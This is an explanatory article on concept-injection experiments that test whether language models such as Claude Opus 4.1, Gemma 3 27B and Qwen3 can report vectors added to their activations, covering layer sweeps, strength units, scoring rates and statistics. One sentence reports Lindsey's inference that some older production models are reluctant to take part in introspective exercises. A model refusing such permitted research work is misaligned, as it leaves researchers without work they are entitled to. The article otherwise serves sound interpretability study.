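# At what depth can a language model report a concept injected into its activations?

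## What does a concept-injection layer sweep measure?

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a large language model can report on its own internal states. Researchers take a pattern of activity that stands for a concept, such as bread, and add it to the model's internal activity while the model reads an unrelated prompt. They then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey (2025) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. The method builds on activation steering, an older technique that adds such patterns to change what a model writes.

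A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, and researchers can inject a concept at any of them. A layer sweep repeats the experiment over a grid of injection layers and strengths and records how often the model answers correctly at each combination. The success rate peaked about two thirds of the way through the network for Claude Opus 4.1, and at about 60% of the depth for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Other models and tasks have given earlier peaks, or none. The horizontal axis of a sweep plot shows the layer where researchers injected the concept. If the model notices the concept, it does so in a later layer, and a sweep alone does not show which one.

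### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers (5,376 of them in Gemma 3 27B). Each layer takes in a vector *r*, computes an update *f(r)*, and passes *r + f(r)* to the next layer. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into scores, called logits, for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples the next token, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to be chosen.

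Each layer has a feed-forward network (MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP processes each token position separately. The attention heads weight earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and copy information from those tokens' residual streams into the current token's.

In this design, information within one token moves only to later layers. Later tokens can pick it up through attention, but attention in layer 20 uses the output of layer 19, so information also moves to later layers when it passes between tokens. It can return to the first layers only through a word that the model samples and then receives as input.

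Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested part of this directly in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector to the tokens of one sentence at layer 6, then blocked all attention from later tokens to that sentence in the layers above. The disturbance at the later tokens fell to exactly zero, so it had reached them only through attention.

A sweep therefore changes how many layers the injected vector can affect. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, numbered from 0. Until the model starts writing, a vector added at the output of layer 37 can affect only the 24 layers after it. To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the injection layer's number by the total number of layers, which here gives a relative depth of 37/62, or about 60%.

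A model may detect an injected concept by reading a word it has already written. In one of Lindsey's trials, which injected the concept "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought. It then described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and said that it did detect something. By then the word was in the text the model was reading, where any reader could have found it odd. Lindsey therefore requires that the causal path from the internal state to the report stay inside the model and not pass through its earlier output.

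### From "Tell me about bread" to a concept vector

To build a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the model's reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, among them desks, laughter and glaciers, and averaged the results. The concept vector is the difference:

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − mean of *h* over the baseline words

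The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, such as someone asking for information. What remains should be mostly about bread, but it may carry other things too. Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about bread, and he cautions that the vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one.

Injection then consists of one addition at the chosen layer:

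*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* and *h′* are the residual stream before and after the intervention, and α is the injection strength. The remaining layers run as usual on the altered vector. The prompt stays the same, so a correct answer about bread cannot come from it.

Methods for computing the concept vector vary in detail. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, averaged activations over all the tokens of the prompt instead of using only the last one. Rubin and colleagues used the phrase "Here is a word:" followed by the concept, and averaged over the concept's tokens.

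### The standard prompt and the four rates

In the standard prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can access its internals, have found patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and can inject these patterns as "thoughts". The researcher adds that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and half will be controls. The prompt supplies "Ok." as the model's reply. The researcher then starts the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

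A second language model usually grades the answers. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the 2026 edition of Lindsey's paper lists what a successful answer needs: the model must say that it notices a thought, name the right concept, claim detection before it mentions the word, and stay coherent. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who worked mainly on Gemma 3 27B, split performance into four rates:

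- The *detection rate* is the share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice a thought.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of trials without injection on which it makes the same claim.
- The *introspection rate* is the share of injected trials on which it both claims detection and names the right concept.
- The *forced identification rate* is the share of injected trials on which it names the right concept after researchers have started its answer for it, with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about".

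Eight invented trials show how these come apart. The last column is a separate run with the same injection and the forced opening.

| Trial | Injected concept | Free answer | Answer after the forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bread | Yes, about bread | bread |
| 2 | dust | Yes, about apples | dust |
| 3 | oceans | No | oceans |
| 4 | silver | No | apples |
| 5 | none | No | – |
| 6 | none | Yes, about apples | – |
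| 7 | none | No | – |
| 8 | none | No | – |

The model claims detection on two of the four injected trials, a detection rate of 50%, and on one of the four controls, a false positive rate of 25%. It both claims detection and names the right concept only on trial 1, so the introspection rate is 25%. Forced identification succeeds three times out of four, or 75%. On trial 3, the model denies noticing anything but names the concept when researchers supply the "yes" at the start of its answer. The introspection rate can never exceed the detection rate, but the forced identification rate can, as it does here.

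Macar and colleagues credit a model with introspective awareness only where its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate, so a model that says "yes" on 40% of both injected and control trials gets no credit. Control trials have no injection layer, so the whole sweep shares one false positive rate. Comparing detection rates with it can't show whether injection at some layers makes the model say "yes" more often whatever it is asked. Researchers need further control questions to detect that bias.

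The detection rate also depends on how garbled answers are counted. Strong injections often produce garbled text, more so at some layers than at others. Macar and colleagues count a garbled answer as a failure to detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) computes the rate over coherent answers only. Suppose that 100 injected trials yield 40 garbled answers and 60 coherent ones, 30 of which claim detection. The first method gives a rate of 30% and the second gives 50%. If more answers are garbled at certain layers, the rate could therefore drop at those layers under the first method but stay flat under the second.

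Small differences between neighbouring layers may be sampling noise. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a true success rate of 20% would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Macar and colleagues swept Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, which gives a much steadier curve.

### Choices that differ between sweeps

Experiments differ in which tokens receive the injection. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and covers every token from there on. In localization tasks, the model must say which of several sentences or tokens received the injection, so researchers alter only that one. Hahami and colleagues inject into one of ten sentences, Rubin and colleagues into one of nine, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, into one of ten tokens. To score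 localization, all three groups take the label with the highest logit as the model's answer, so they need no judge, and chance accuracy is one in nine or one in ten. This measure is cleaner, but localization is a different task from detection, and the two may peak at different layers.

**Injection can continue during the answer or stop before it.** Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reply. Each new word then comes from a residual stream already shifted towards the injected concept, such as bread, and this alone makes the model likelier to write "bread". In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald instead stopped injecting at the end of the user's message, which hurt the model's ability to name the concept far more than its ability to notice the injection. The answer can still draw on the injected part of the prompt, because a transformer caches what its attention heads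 need from earlier tokens. But the model has to retrieve the concept from that cache, without the vector being added again at each word.

Lindsey extracted each vector at the same layer where he injected it, and most later sweeps do the same. Moving the injection from layer 10 to layer 40 therefore changes both the injection site and the vector. Lindsey points out that a peak in the scores thus reflects where the model represents concepts as well as how it processes them. He recorded activations at the final colon of the prompt, a token that is identical for every concept, so any information about the concept must have reached it through attention. In the earliest layers, little of that information may have arrived, so a poor score there could be due to a poor vector. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to hold the vector fixed while moving the injection, or vary the extraction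 and injection layers independently.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts across the whole block of layers 26 to 53 in two 80-layer models. Such a design can show that a model detects injections, but it cannot tie the effect to a particular depth.

### What a strength of 5 means

Strength causes more confusion than any of these choices, because the same strength value can have very different effects. The model doesn't detect an injection that is too weak, and one that is too strong overwhelms it. When Lindsey injected "dust" at high strength, Claude wrote about a speck of dust as though it could see one. Useful strengths lie in between, and their range may differ between layers, so sweeps normally vary strength as well as depth.

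The three units in use are all based on a vector's norm, which is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

Macar and colleagues multiply the raw concept vector by the injection strength. At layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, these vectors have an average norm of 4,664, so a strength of 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. Hahami and colleagues scale the concept vector to a unit vector, which has length 1, so a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 4. Rubin and colleagues also start from a unit vector but multiply it by the typical activation norm at the injection layer, which is the median over the tokens of their sentences. A strength of 4 then adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. Zou and colleagues do nearly the same, but use the activation norm of the one token they alter instead of the median.

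A single ratio converts between the units:

relative strength = α × (norm of *v*) ÷ (norm of *h*)

The injected vector's length relative to the existing activation matters more than its absolute length, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. A vector that is small relative to the activation is still relatively small after the rescaling.

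Hahami and colleagues got their best localization by adding a unit vector multiplied by 5 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rubin and colleagues ran 40 neutral sentences through the same model and found a median activation norm of 2.464 at that layer. They calculated a relative strength of 5 ÷ 2.464, or about 2.03, so the added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation there. If the two are at right angles, the sum points about 64 degrees away from the original direction.

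If the coefficient stays at 5 but the injection moves to a deeper layer where the norm is, for illustration, 20, the relative strength falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Under the same assumption, the activation's direction turns by only 14 degrees. Changing only the layer has made the injection eight times weaker relative to the norm.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activation norms rise exponentially with depth in every model they tested, since each layer adds its output to what is already there. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that mean norms in the small model Llama 3.2 1B rise from 9.26 at the first layer to 941.86 deep in the network. The paper gives the second figure for layer 31, but the model has only 16 layers, so the hundredfold growth is safer to use than the exact position. With these norms, a coefficient of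 5 is about half the activation's length at the first layer and about 0.5% of it at the deeper one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the general point that one fixed coefficient can be negligible at one injection site and overwhelming at another.

A sweep with unit vectors and a fixed coefficient therefore favors early layers. Sweeps with raw vectors are probably less biased, because the difference between two activations tends to grow with the activations, though the two may not grow at the same rate. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that norms increase with model size and that researchers usually report steering coefficients without correcting for this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues needed a strength of 2.5 for one of their 80-layer models and used 10 for the other.

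Relative strength is the best of the three units for comparing layers, but Rubin and colleagues warn that the same ratio can disrupt a model's processing to different degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) give one reason in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Across seven models, information about a concept was almost entirely in the direction, while length affected how fluent the steered model remained. How far a given injection turns the activation depends on the angle between the injected vector and the original activation, which the ratio leaves out.

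The main designs differ on nearly all of these points:

| Experiment | Injected tokens | Unit of strength | Strengths tried | Layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude models | from just before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer | raw vector | 1, 2, 4, 8 | about evenly spaced over the full depth |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | the same | raw vector | 3.5 to 6 | every fifth layer from 20 to 90 |
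| Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, localization | one of ten sentences | unit vector | 2 to 20 | 11 layers from 0 to 20, out of 32 |
| Zou and colleagues, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters | one of ten tokens | that token's own norm | 1 to 8 | every layer |
| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | one of nine sentences | median norm at the layer | 0.25 to 4 | 0, 6, 16, 32 and 48, out of 64 |

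The layers each study tested, listed in the last column, limit what it could have found. A sweep that starts at layer 20 will miss a peak at layer 3, and a sweep of five layers can locate a peak only roughly.

### Reading the activations directly

Researchers can also look for the injected information without asking the model. The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and output step directly to a middle layer's residual stream, producing output-word scores as if the network ended there. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled trials to read information from the activations, such as which of nine sentences received the injection.

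Both tools add a second depth, the readout layer, which must be above the injection layer for the injection to be detectable. Rubin and colleagues, for example, inject at layer 0 and probe at layer 24. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at layer 24 in a form that a simple classifier can use. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information when it answers.

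## At what depth did Claude models notice and name injected concepts?

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength in Lindsey's sweep. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. The sweep covered nine of Anthropic's production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share a production model's pretraining but were later trained not to refuse requests.

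### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy:* the description is true.
- *Grounding:* the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded.
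- *Internality:* the causal path runs inside the model and not through text that it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation:* the model registers that it is in the state before it reports this, or while it does so.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because that has become the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have recognized anything before writing the word.

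The standard prompt asks whether the model notices an injected thought because an urge to write "bread" doesn't answer that question. To say yes on injected trials and no on the others, the model has to work out something about its own state, even if it is only that part of it doesn't fit the context. Lindsey regards such answers as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and did not look for the representation itself.

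Lindsey's instructions to the judge require the model to claim it notices a thought before it names the concept, but they are fairly lenient about what counts as a claim. An answer fails if the model denies noticing a thought, names the concept, and only then corrects itself. "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept passes, although it doesn't mention an injection.

### The peak in Claude Opus 4.1

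Each cell of the grid had 50 trials, with concepts drawn from a list of 50 words such as dust, origami, secrecy and bread. Of the four strengths Lindsey tried, 2 and 4 worked about equally well in Opus 4.1. He plots the model's success at each layer for strength 2, and it peaks at one specific layer. Claude Opus 4 also reached about 20%.

In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect a thought. If the actual false positive rate were 3%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false positives in 100 trials, but even 3% is far below the 20% success rate. The comparison also understates the difference, because a success requires naming the right concept, while a claim to detect any concept counts as a false positive.

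In the other models, the success rate typically peaked in the latter half of the network, though not always as sharply. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the rest, more capable models were not reliably better. Some helpful-only variants often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, but the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had significantly more true positives than false positives. Lindsey infers that some older production models are simply reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. In base models, which have had no training after pretraining, the true positive rate never exceeded the false positive rate.

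Injecting a concept vector might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no rise in "yes" answers. The later post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can miss a shift in the underlying scores.

Another possible explanation, which looks unlikely, is that the vector pushes Claude to talk about bread and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt so that Claude could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it mention bread without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

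Success depended much more on whether Claude knew about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection at the best layer raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. In one, Claude described "architectural spaces" layered within its processing while the amphitheater vector was active.

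At the best layer and strength 2, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition, and had at least some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs. This comparison used a single layer, so it doesn't show whether names or objects would do better at another depth.

### What happened away from the peak

Even at the best setting, Claude failed on about four trials out of five. At low strengths, it usually denied any injected thought. Claude failed to detect some concepts even at strengths that were sufficient for others, so low strength cannot explain every failure. In other trials, Claude mentioned the concept while denying that it had detected one. With the "ocean" vector active, it wrote that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

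At high injection strengths, the concept dominated Claude's responses. When "vegetables" was injected, Claude wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as though it were a person. When "poetry" was injected, it ignored the question and began a poetic sentence.

But a large disturbance alone is not enough for Claude to detect an injection. Lindsey also injected random vectors, and Claude noticed none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100. At strength 4, Claude noticed concept vectors with their sign reversed about as often as ordinary ones. The words Claude offered for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects Claude made them up.

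**Injection after the peak layer** sometimes led Claude to mention the concept without recognizing an injected thought, or to recognize one only after writing the word. In one late-layer trial, for example, Claude first denied any injected thought and then noticed its own phrase "typical amphitheaters". The scoring rule rejects any answer that names the concept before claiming a detection, so it accounts for some of the decline after the peak. A more lenient rule would accept some of these answers and might give a broader or slightly later peak.

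Lindsey says almost nothing about **injection before the peak layer**. He describes a sharp peak, which implies that success was lower there too, but he doesn't explain why. Claude might have missed the injection, or noticed it but named the wrong concept. The vector might also have carried little of the concept, since Lindsey extracted each vector at the layer where he injected it.

The choice of strength 2 for the plot may also matter. If the raw vectors are shorter relative to the activations in early layers, some injections there may have failed because they were below the threshold. Using the best strength at each layer would give a fairer comparison.

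### How precisely 50 trials locate the peak

A success rate of 20% in one cell of the grid means 10 successes in 50 trials. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.2, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives (0.238 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, so the true rate at that layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

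The interval is also valid only if the experimenter chose the cell, meaning the combination of layer and strength, before seeing the results. Picking the best cell afterward tends to overstate its true success rate, because chance helps determine which cell scores highest. Suppose that five cells each have a true success rate of 15%. The best of the five will average about 10.5 successes in 50 trials, or 21%, and at least one will reach 10 successes in about 69% of such experiments. An observed best score of 20% is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 15% in several neighboring cells.

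The original 20% is probably only modestly inflated by picking the combination of layer and strength that happened to score highest. The trial with the altered prompt gave 18%, and it seems likely that Lindsey ran it at the layer and strength he had already picked. If so, that selection did not inflate the 18%.

The peak's location is less certain than its height. If the best layer scored 10 out of 50 and its neighbor 6 out of 50, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the order of the two layers could easily reverse in a second run. By Fisher's exact test, a common test for comparing two small counts, the neighbor would have to score 2 or fewer for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This calculation also assumes that the experimenter chose the two layers in advance.

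The depth estimate is also imprecise because Lindsey tested a selection of layers, and the true optimum could lie between two of them. "About two thirds" identifies only a region of the network, probably several layers wide.

The best layer is harder to identify in models with lower success rates. If a model's true rate is 4% at its best layer and 2% elsewhere, fifty trials per layer would yield on average two successes at the best layer and one at each of the others. That difference is hard to detect, so the apparent peak could be at almost any layer. Some of the blunter peaks in other Claude models may reflect small counts rather than a real difference in how the models work.

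### Other tasks, and an earlier peak

Lindsey ran two further injection experiments on the same models with the same concept vectors. Both experiments added the vectors only to the tokens of one sentence, at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

One experiment tests whether a model can tell an injected thought from the text it is reading. Claude reads a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" while the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", is injected into its activations on that sentence. In one run, the prompt asks which word Claude thinks about when it reads the sentence. A judge then picks the closest match to the reply from ten words, including the injected one, so chance is 10%. In a separate run, the prompt asks Claude to repeat the sentence exactly. A sentence–concept pair counts as a success only if both answers are right.

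All the models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 performed best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model, at the same layer as in the main experiment. This makes the location more credible, because a chance peak would have been unlikely to recur at the same layer in a different task. One concern about the main experiment was that the vector remained active while Claude wrote its answer, but the best layer was the same in this task, where the vector was active only on the sentence.

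The result still depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey found that the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately". He considers the ability unsurprising, since earlier research had found abstract representations in middle and late layers. Claude may use different attention heads to retrieve the text and the "thought".

In the other experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". Prefilling means writing the start of a reply on the model's behalf. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say the word, and Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to Claude's activations on the earlier sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

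Two controls showed that this effect depended on which concept was injected and when. Lindsey compared the matching vector with the vector for a random other word, to check whether any disturbance would produce the effect. He also injected the matching vector only after the prefilled word, on the question about whether Claude had meant it, and found no similar effect. Claude seems to have compared the prefilled word with activations from before that word appeared.

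For this task, Opus 4.1's best layer was slightly past halfway, and injection at the two-thirds layer was not effective. The second finding matters more because the two-thirds layer worked well in the other two tasks, which suggests a real difference, whereas the best layers of two noisy curves can differ by chance. The quality of the concept vectors alone cannot explain the two-thirds peak, because all three tasks used the same vectors.

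| Task | Tokens that receive the vector | What counts as success | Best layer in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and name an injected thought | from just before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer | a claim of detection, then the right concept | about two thirds |
| Separate a thought from text | one sentence | the right concept in one run, the exact sentence in the other | about two thirds |
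| Accept a prefilled word | one sentence, before the prefilled word | Claude says that it meant the word | slightly past halfway |

Lindsey concludes that Claude has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty of introspection. The prefill task may need a circuit that checks whether a word fits what the model was about to output, which is different from putting a concept into words. If so, Claude would have no single best depth for introspection.

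In another experiment, without injection, Lindsey told Claude to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how closely its activations aligned with that word's concept vector. The difference in alignment between the two instructions typically emerged in the latter half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation was back to baseline by the last layer. Claude could therefore represent a concept in its later layers without being about to write it.

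### Later Claude models

Lindsey finished these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic researchers have since repeated a version of the injected-thought test on that model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) plots the results against injection strength, not injection layer, so it does not show whether the peak at two thirds of the model's depth persists in a newer Claude.

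Their method, the "Jacobian lens", does give an independent view of depth. It estimates how much an activation at a given layer raises the chance that the model will write each word, now or later, averaged over many texts. It refines the logit lens by correcting for the way representations change between layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It returned words for abstract concepts from about 38% of depth, and the word the model was about to write from about 92%.

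Gurnee and colleagues then split concept vectors, made with Lindsey's method, into two parts: one that could be expressed using a few of the lens's word directions, and the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it alone on the user's message led Claude to name the concept far more often than injecting the remainder did, even when the remainder was several times stronger. Most of a concept vector may therefore contribute little to the report.

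The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle band that best relay these word directions between tokens. Claude's rate of reporting the injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers caused no drop. The 54% is not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because this version of the test appears to start Claude's answer with a claim of detection, which makes it closer to forced identification.

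Both of Lindsey's best layers fall inside the band from 38% to 92% of the way through the network. If Opus 4.1 has a similar band, vectors taken from its first third would contain little that the model could put into words, and early injection should fail. But the band covers more than half of the network, so it cannot explain why one layer about two thirds of the way through would do much better than its neighbors. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that the early layers may hold reportable content that their lens does not detect.

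## Do noticing and naming peak at the same depth?

In Gemma 3 27B, noticing and naming peak at different depths. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at a range of layers and scored detection and forced identification separately. Detection peaked for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept rising towards the late layers. The introspection rate, which requires both noticing and naming, was highest at layer 37 of 62 with an injection strength of 4. Lindsey's curves for Claude show only the combined rate, so we can't tell from them which ability produced the peak two thirds of the way through the model.

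### Two curves and one band

Macar and colleagues consider naming less puzzling than noticing, because a vector added shortly before the output can make the model write "bread" even if nothing in the network has detected the injection. Forcing the model to answer "yes" also lets the identification curve rise at depths where the model would rarely say "yes" on its own.

Macar and colleagues also checked whether the model is best at naming the concepts it notices most often. Because detection and forced identification come from separate runs, the comparison is across concepts. The two rates correlated positively only for injections in middle to late layers. They infer that noticing and naming rely on mostly separate mechanisms, which may overlap at some depths. The missing correlation in early layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because forced identification is lower there, and if most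 concepts score near zero, there is little variation for detection to correlate with.

At layer 37 and strength 4, the average detection rate was 38.2%, but few concepts had rates near that average. In 100 trials per concept, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It almost always detected garlic and trees but never detected silk, mirrors or irony. A detection curve can therefore rise between two layers because more concepts become detectable, even if detection of the rest doesn't improve. Some undetected concepts still affected Gemma's answers. With "irony" injected, it reported no injected thought and then wrote that it felt "like a character in a philosophical joke".

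The introspection rate is a product:

introspection rate = detection rate × share of detections that come with the right name

If the first factor peaks early and the second keeps rising, the product can peak somewhere in between. The figures below are invented to show this.

| Relative depth of injection | Detection rate | Share of detections with the right name | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
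| 20% | 15% | 5% | about 1% |
| 40% | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 85% | 8.5% |

Detection is best at 40% of depth and naming at 80%, but the combined rate peaks at 60%. From 40% to 60%, detections fall by a ninth while the share of them named correctly triples. By 80%, three quarters of the remaining detections are lost, and naming improves much less. The combined rate is the detection rate times the share of detections named correctly, so it peaks where the proportional loss in detection cancels the proportional gain in naming, which doesn't require anything special to happen at 60% of depth.

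At layer 37, the share of detections in which Gemma named the concept correctly ranged from 46.9% for rarely detected concepts to 66.1% for those it detected at least 90% of the time. Multiplying these shares by the average detection rate gives an estimated introspection rate (how often the model both detects a concept and names it correctly) of roughly 18% to 25%.

### A second sweep of the same model

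Using raw concept vectors could have shaped these curves. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *Did I See It or Think It?* that the raw vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. This makes early injections relatively weaker than later ones unless the activations grow just as fast.

Their own sweep used relative strength instead and covered seven layers and five strengths. They studied models that accept images, so they showed Gemma a plain gray picture and asked what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was. A trial counted as a success if Gemma said "yes", named the right concept, and did not report the concept as something in the picture. The success rate was zero at layer 21, reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37.

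The peak falls at the same layer when strength is relative, so vector length alone is unlikely to have produced it. The 38% rate comes from the best cell of a grid tested on 50 concepts, but the rate was still 33% on 100 concepts not used to choose that cell. Only seven layers were tested, so a neighboring layer might do slightly better. Neither group injected the same vector at different layers, so poorer vectors from the early layers could have caused the low scores there.

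The best layer also depended on what else the model was processing. When the picture showed an unrelated object, detection at layer 37 fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, but at layer 33 it was still 45%. Even at layer 33, Gemma correctly reported both the object and the injected thought on only 9% of trials.

### Do models merely find the text odd?

Lederman and Mahowald found a wider gap between noticing and naming in a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. They used Lindsey's prompt and 821 concepts, his 50 plus 771 other common nouns. For Qwen, they ran one trial per concept at each combination of 15 layers and five strengths, or 61,575 trials in total. For Llama, they tried eight layers, labelled 20 to 90 in steps of 10, at nine strengths from 3 to 11, but based the main analysis on strengths 7 to 10.

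The coherence filter removed garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers but kept coherent denials that the model has thoughts. An injection strength qualified for the main Llama analysis if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and detection reached 25% at the best layer. The first condition is lenient because 5% of 821 trials is only 41 answers. Most points are based on 700 to 800 coherent answers, but Qwen's coherence drops sharply at L65 to L75, where its naming is also best. Its late naming peak is therefore based on a more heavily filtered set of answers than its results at early layers.

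Lederman and Mahowald asked whether a model that reports an injection has any access to its own state. Steering a model towards bread makes it assign a higher probability to text about bread. Neither the prompt nor the prefilled "Ok." mentions bread, so the model may assign both a low probability. It could then infer that someone has tampered with it. Lederman and Mahowald call this explanation *probability matching*, and it requires the model to judge only how probable the text is.

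To test it, they showed the model a transcript in which a researcher explains thought injection to another, fictional model, which replies "Ok." They then asked whether the fictional model had received an injected thought, while still injecting the vector into the model that was answering. If the answering model were simply reacting to an odd transcript, it should report an injection in the fictional model as often as in itself.

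Neither model ever reported an injection when it had received none itself. When they had received one, both sometimes reported an injection in another model, so not all of their "yes" answers can be real reports of their own state. But they usually reported injections in themselves more often, a difference Lederman and Mahowald call the first-person advantage. In Qwen, this advantage was largest at L25 to L35. It was 46 percentage points at L30 and strength 5, and 51 points at L25 and strength 6, which means Qwen reported an injection in itself in at least 51% of coherent answers at that last setting. In Llama, the advantage peaked at L40 to L50 and never exceeded 15 points.

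At later layers in Qwen (L65 to L75), suspicion of the other model rose steeply, and at the highest strengths it exceeded the model's reports about itself. Lederman and Mahowald at first interpreted the early advantage of self-reports as evidence of direct access to internal states. They placed its peak at 25% to 35% of depth, far earlier than the two thirds that Lindsey reported for Claude. The two figures measure different things because Lindsey's success rate also requires the model to name the concept correctly. In Qwen, naming peaked at L70, much closer to Lindsey's figure.

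Llama does not fit the pattern of early noticing and late naming, because its naming peaked at layer 30, before its first-person advantage did. In both models, naming was best at the layer where suspicion of the other model was highest. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the correct names are guesses made after the fact.

Lederman and Mahowald found evidence against modesty as an explanation for the first-person advantage. Under this explanation, models rely on the oddness of the text but are more reluctant to attribute strange states to others than to themselves. The researchers replaced the "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Blood," which gave a model without an injection good reason to find the conversation odd. Qwen suspected an injection in the other model in 58% of cases and Llama in 29%, but neither ever reported one in itself, which is the reverse of what modesty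 predicts.

Injecting the matching concept into Qwen at L45 cut its suspicion of the other model from 58% to 34%, presumably because the word no longer looked out of place. In the first-person version, Qwen's detection rose instead. The visible word also raised correct naming in Qwen at L65 from 10.5% to 30.9%, and in Llama at L50 from 4.5% to 17.1%. These correct names are weak evidence of access to the injected content, because the model could read the answer in the conversation.

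### The authors' second thoughts about direct access

In April 2026, Lederman and Mahowald revised the paper, originally titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, and explained why they had lost confidence in this reading. The prompt about the other model was one long message that quoted a transcript, while the prompt about the model itself was a short live exchange. When they told Qwen that the quoted transcript was its own conversation, its detection rate at early layers was still low. Much of the gap they had attributed to direct access therefore came from the form of the prompt, probably its length.

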